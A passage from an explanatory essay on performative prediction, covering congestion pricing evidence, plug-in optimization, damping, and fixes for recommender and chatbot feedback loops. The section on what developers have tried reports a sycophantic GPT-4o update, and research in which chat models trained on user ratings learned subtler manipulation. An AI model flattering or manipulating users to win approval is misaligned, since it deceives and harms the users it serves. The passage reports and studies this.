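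More recent traffic figures are harder to interpret. *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* (Nessen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the MTA put the reduction in Manhattan traffic at 15 percent, but it doesn't give the baseline. The MTA published a comparison with historical entries for the first year but no longer maintains it, according to slides from a Transportation Research Board (TRB) webinar.

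### Roads outside the toll zone

Before the toll began, most economists in one survey were unsure whether it would push traffic onto roads just outside the zone. Cook and colleagues found that speeds rose on those roads too, especially the ones many drivers took to reach the zone. Untolled trips far outnumber tolled ones, so their small individual gains add up to most of the total benefit to drivers.

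An earlier version of the study, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, covers only the first two months but gives more detail. Speeds rose by 16 percent on roads where at least 80 percent of the cars had been heading for the zone, and by 4 percent on roads where less than 20 percent had been. In the Bronx, however, speeds fell by 2.5 percent.

New York's result may not carry over to other cities. The same paper cites research showing that London's charge reduced traffic on toll-free roads leading into the center, while Milan's increased traffic on roads that drivers could use to avoid downtown.

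Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026) found in *Congestion Pricing and Emergency Medical Service Response* that ambulances also benefited. Their total travel times fell by 63 to 70 seconds, or 5 to 6 percent, with little sign that delays had moved to neighboring areas.

Spillovers can also distort estimates of a toll's harm. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) first compares Manhattan with other parts of New York, which makes visits to Manhattan appear to fall by 6.5 percent. But those other areas are a poor baseline if the toll also changes how people move around them. When the paper instead groups places by how people travel between them, the change is no longer significant.

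### Air quality, costs and court cases

In January 2026, the MTA's press release *ICYMI* (2026) reported that pollution in the zone had fallen 22 percent. That August, the New York City Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026) found no significant change in the zone's air quality attributable to the toll. The department estimated what pollution would have been without the toll, using weather data and a control site on the Van Wyck Expressway, where it expected no change in traffic.

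The city's emissions suggest a small effect. Traffic produces about 14 percent of New York's fine-particle emissions and 20 percent of its nitrogen oxides. If traffic emissions fell in proportion to the number of cars, 10 percent fewer cars would reduce the city's fine-particle emissions by only about 1.4 percent and its nitrogen oxides by about 2 percent.

The toll raised $468 million after expenses through October 2025. Low-income drivers pay half price after their first ten trips in a month. Taxi passengers pay 75 cents a trip, and Uber and Lyft passengers pay $1.50. Cook and colleagues cite a 2024 argument that these charges are too low, because a taxi trip probably causes as much congestion as a trip in a private car. Taxis and other hired cars now make up a larger share of the vehicles entering the toll zone, and Vital City reports that taxis spend more time cruising for passengers.

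The toll was still in force in November 2026. In March, Judge Lewis Liman ruled against the Trump administration's attempt to end it, and the administration appealed in June (Yemi, *Trump DOJ scrambles for new excuse after judge’s 'breathtaking' rebuke*). In July, a federal appeals court rejected a separate challenge by two suburban counties (Uebelacker, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*, 2026). Political Wire's *Judge Blocks Trump From Killing NYC Congestion Pricing* (2026) reported another defeat for the administration on November 24, but did not make clear whether this was a new ruling. A week earlier, the administration had offered other large cities $100 million in grants that could fund similar tolls (Nessen).

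### Taking road space away

If new lanes attract traffic, removing lanes should make some of it disappear. The road in the earlier example takes 20 minutes when empty and 23 at capacity. If a city removes 10 percent of its capacity and nobody changes their plans, the trip takes 94 seconds longer. If traffic instead responds with the urban Israeli elasticity of 0.75, about 8 percent of it disappears and the trip takes 20 seconds longer.

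That calculation assumes that people respond as strongly to losing a lane as to gaining one, which may not be true. In Israel most of the response to new roads came from people buying cars, and someone who already owns a car may keep it for years after the road gets slower.

*Disappearing traffic? The story so far* (Cairns, Atkins and Goodwin, 2002) provides the best-known evidence. It reviews more than 70 cases in eleven countries where cities had reduced road space for cars. In half the cases, more than 11 percent of the vehicles that had used the road or area could not be found in the surrounding area afterward. A few very large reductions raised the average to 22 percent.

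A city can't use these figures to predict the effects of its next project, because the cases were not a random sample and cities are more likely to close a street if drivers have other options. The counts also miss drivers who take a long detour outside the area. Similarly, when Minnesota shut off its ramp meters, freeway traffic fell 9 percent, and researchers found little of the missing traffic on the parallel streets they monitored.

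Removing a lane and charging a toll both discourage driving. A toll moves money from drivers to the city, which can spend it, but the extra delay from removing a lane is lost time. The benefit of removing a lane therefore has to come from what replaces it, such as a bus lane or a wider sidewalk. People who gave up trips also lose something, even though they no longer appear in the traffic counts. A city can instead redistribute capacity without removing any. The P0 signal policy does this by keeping green time available for wide roads that drivers aren't using yet.

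### Optimizing through the response

A more direct correction is to predict how people will respond to each setting and choose the best one with those responses in mind. New York's planners did this when they modeled traffic under the congestion toll before introducing it. In NYU Tandon's *Has New York’s congestion pricing reduced congestion?*, a panelist says the early results were exactly what the models predicted.

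Lin and Zrnic (2024), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, turn this approach into a general method for predictive models. It has three steps:

1. Deploy a range of randomly chosen models and record the data that each one produces.
2. Use those records to fit a model of the response, which is an estimate of the distribution map D(θ).
3. Calculate which θ would have the lowest loss if the estimated map were correct.

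The third step needs no further data, because the operator can evaluate any θ on the estimated map.

Lin and Zrnic illustrate the method with a biased coin. The same mathematics could describe a town that publishes a forecast θ of the share of households that will recycle, where a higher forecast encourages more of them to do so. Suppose the true share is

0.5 + μθ + ηθ²,

but the town's analysts assume a straight line, 0.5 + βθ. If they try forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, a large trial will give them β = μ + 0.75η. For squared loss, their best forecast is then

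θ = (1 − β)/(2(1 − 2β)),

provided that β is at most one third. The table compares this with retraining when the true response is slightly curved (μ = 0.1 and η = 0.1) and when it is strongly curved (μ = 0.05 and η = 0.3).

| Method | Forecast, slight curve | Loss | Forecast, strong curve | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 59.5% | 0.2410 | 66.7% | 0.222 |
| Plug-in optimization | 63.5% | 0.2402 | 80.6% | 0.200 |
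| True optimum | 63.4% | 0.2402 | 100% | 0.150 |

When the response curves slightly, the straight-line model is wrong but still leads almost exactly to the right forecast. With a strong curve, it still does better than retraining but achieves less than a third of the possible improvement. More data wouldn't help, because no straight line fits the response.

Lin and Zrnic prove that the method's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

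2 × (misspecification error + statistical error).

The misspecification error is the largest gap between the true performative risk and the risk calculated from the best-fitting response model. Collecting more data does not change it. The statistical error comes from a limited sample, and in a broad class of problems, quadrupling the data halves it. Methods that assume nothing about the response avoid misspecification but can learn extremely slowly. One such method needs about 2,000 times as much data to halve its error bound for a model with ten parameters.

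The guarantee can be loose, though. Suppose the loss is always between 0 and 1, and the response model is right about 95 percent of people while the other 5 percent behave arbitrarily. Even with unlimited data, the bound allows the chosen model's loss to be up to 0.2 above the optimum. An operator that is badly wrong about how people respond could do worse than it would by retraining.

The trial can also harm the people in it, because the first step exposes them to settings that the operator has no reason to think are good. A town can publish several recycling forecasts without much harm, but random interest rates or signal timings are harder to justify.

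### Smaller steps

An operator that can't predict the response may still be able to stop a system from swinging back and forth, by moving only part of the way toward each new result. Engineers call this damping. If ŷ is the current forecast and R(ŷ) is the outcome after people react to it, the next forecast is

ŷ + λ(R(ŷ) − ŷ),

where λ is the size of the step, from 0 to 1.

In the earlier example of published travel times, the only correct forecast was 21.64 minutes. Near that value, raising the forecast by one minute lowers the actual time by about 2.5 minutes. Each update therefore multiplies a small error by roughly 1 − 3.5λ. The forecasts settle only if that factor is between −1 and 1, so λ must be below about 0.57. Starting from 20 minutes, the forecasts are as follows.

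| Forecast (minutes) | Full steps (λ = 1) | Half steps (λ = 0.5) | Quarter steps (λ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Second | 26.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 |
| Third | 13.5 | 20.7 | 21.6 |
| Fourth | 60.4 | 22.5 | 21.6 |

Half steps also reach 21.64 eventually. Damping changes the path to a fixed point but not its location, because the forecast stops changing only when R(ŷ) = ŷ, whatever the value of λ.

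Damping therefore doesn't help if the fixed point is bad. In the example of the platform promoting a new series, each refit cut promotion by a quarter until promotion and profit were both zero. With half steps, each refit would cut promotion by an eighth, and the platform would reach the same result more slowly. According to ICLR Blogposts, refitting a model completely and adjusting it by one small step per round both lead toward the fixed point, because neither uses information about how the data respond to the model.

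Small steps also make a system slow to react to real changes. Suppose an accident adds ten minutes to a trip and drivers hardly respond to the forecast. A full step would correct the forecast in one update. With quarter steps, the forecast will still be more than three minutes too low after four updates, and drivers who trust it will lose time.

### What developers have tried

OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Developers can easily change the feedback in this way, but the new signal can have its own weaknesses. Williams and colleagues, who trained chat models on simulated users' ratings, also tested two remedies: mixing in safety training, and having another language model filter out harmful answers before training. Each helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation.

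Social media platforms could rank posts by what people say they want to see instead of by clicks. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed. Twitter's ranking showed users more angry and hostile political posts, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking by stated preferences would have reduced the hostile posts but might have shown users more posts they already agreed with. The study compared feeds at one point in time, so it doesn't show how stated preferences would change after months of such a ranking.

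A developer can also penalize a recommender for changing what people want. In a 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues used records of past interactions to estimate how a new recommender would shift users' preferences, then trained one to respect users' initial preferences as well as their current ones. The penalized recommender got 30 percent less engagement than one trained only for long-term engagement.

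This correction reduces engagement, so the platform has little commercial reason to adopt it. The penalty also depends on a model of how preferences change, which can be wrong in the same way as the straight line in the recycling example. And giving weight to initial preferences discourages changes that people would welcome as well as unwelcome ones.

Limiting personalization doesn't require such a model. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. The result doesn't show what would happen if everyone had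 a chronological feed, because the other users and the people who write posts were still responding to the usual ranking.

Outsiders can test changes to a feed's ranking without the platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 American election campaign. Showing people fewer hostile partisan posts warmed their feelings toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and showing them more of these posts cooled those feelings by a similar amount. Unlike a simulation, the experiment measured how real people responded to a different ranking, but it lasted only ten days.

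The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. An audit alone doesn't change the loop, but it can give a regulator grounds to demand one of the other corrections. Hudson's proposal to make predictors compete works earlier, by removing their reward for influencing events.

### Is anticipation a form of steering?

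Retraining takes people's behavior as given. An operator that accounts for how people will respond when it optimizes its predictions is choosing among the ways people could behave, and critics can reasonably call that steering. In the recycling example with a strongly curved response, forecasting that everyone will recycle gives the lowest loss because of how the forecast influences people, even though only 85 percent will recycle.

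Fybish and Susnjak summarize two views that the philosopher Donal Khosrowi distinguishes. On the "appraisal" view, a prediction's influence can be good, and operators may use it. On the "mitigation" view, operators should model people's responses to counteract them. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first can let an operator's values shape its predictions until they lose credibility, and the second can mean giving up real benefits.

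One reply to the objection is that an operator influences people whether or not it anticipates their response, and it may have no neutral option. The formulas of Tsoy and colleagues show this for the app that forecasts which of two roads will be less busy. Without a forecast, road A is less busy 60 percent of the time. The only forecast that comes true is 54.3 percent, and publishing it changes the traffic. The app would have to publish a false forecast of 40 percent to leave traffic as it was. Whenever people's response moves the outcome away from the forecast, the forecaster must choose between being accurate and leaving the outcome alone. Minimizing performative risk disturbed traffic less here than ignoring the drivers' response did.

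This reply justifies taking people's response into account, but not every use of it. It matters more whether the operator gains by changing the people who judge it. Persuading drivers that delay is pleasant does not help a toll reduce delay, but a recommender designed to satisfy users can succeed by making them easier to satisfy.

However, even tolls can change people's judgment. In Stockholm, 36 percent of residents supported the charge before it began and 66 percent a year later, according to Cook and colleagues. If the city had followed residents' initial preferences, it would not have introduced the charge. Their change of opinion resembles that of Bob, who disapproved of conspiracy theories until a system exposed him to them.

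People in Stockholm could compare the city with and without the charge before they voted on it in September 2006. By then the trial had ended and traffic had returned, and a majority in the city voted in favor. Most voters in the suburbs that held their own votes were against it, so the result depended on whom the authorities asked. Users of a recommender can seldom make such a comparison. A platform could let them try a different ranking for a month and then choose, but a month may be too short to undo the tastes they acquired under the old one.
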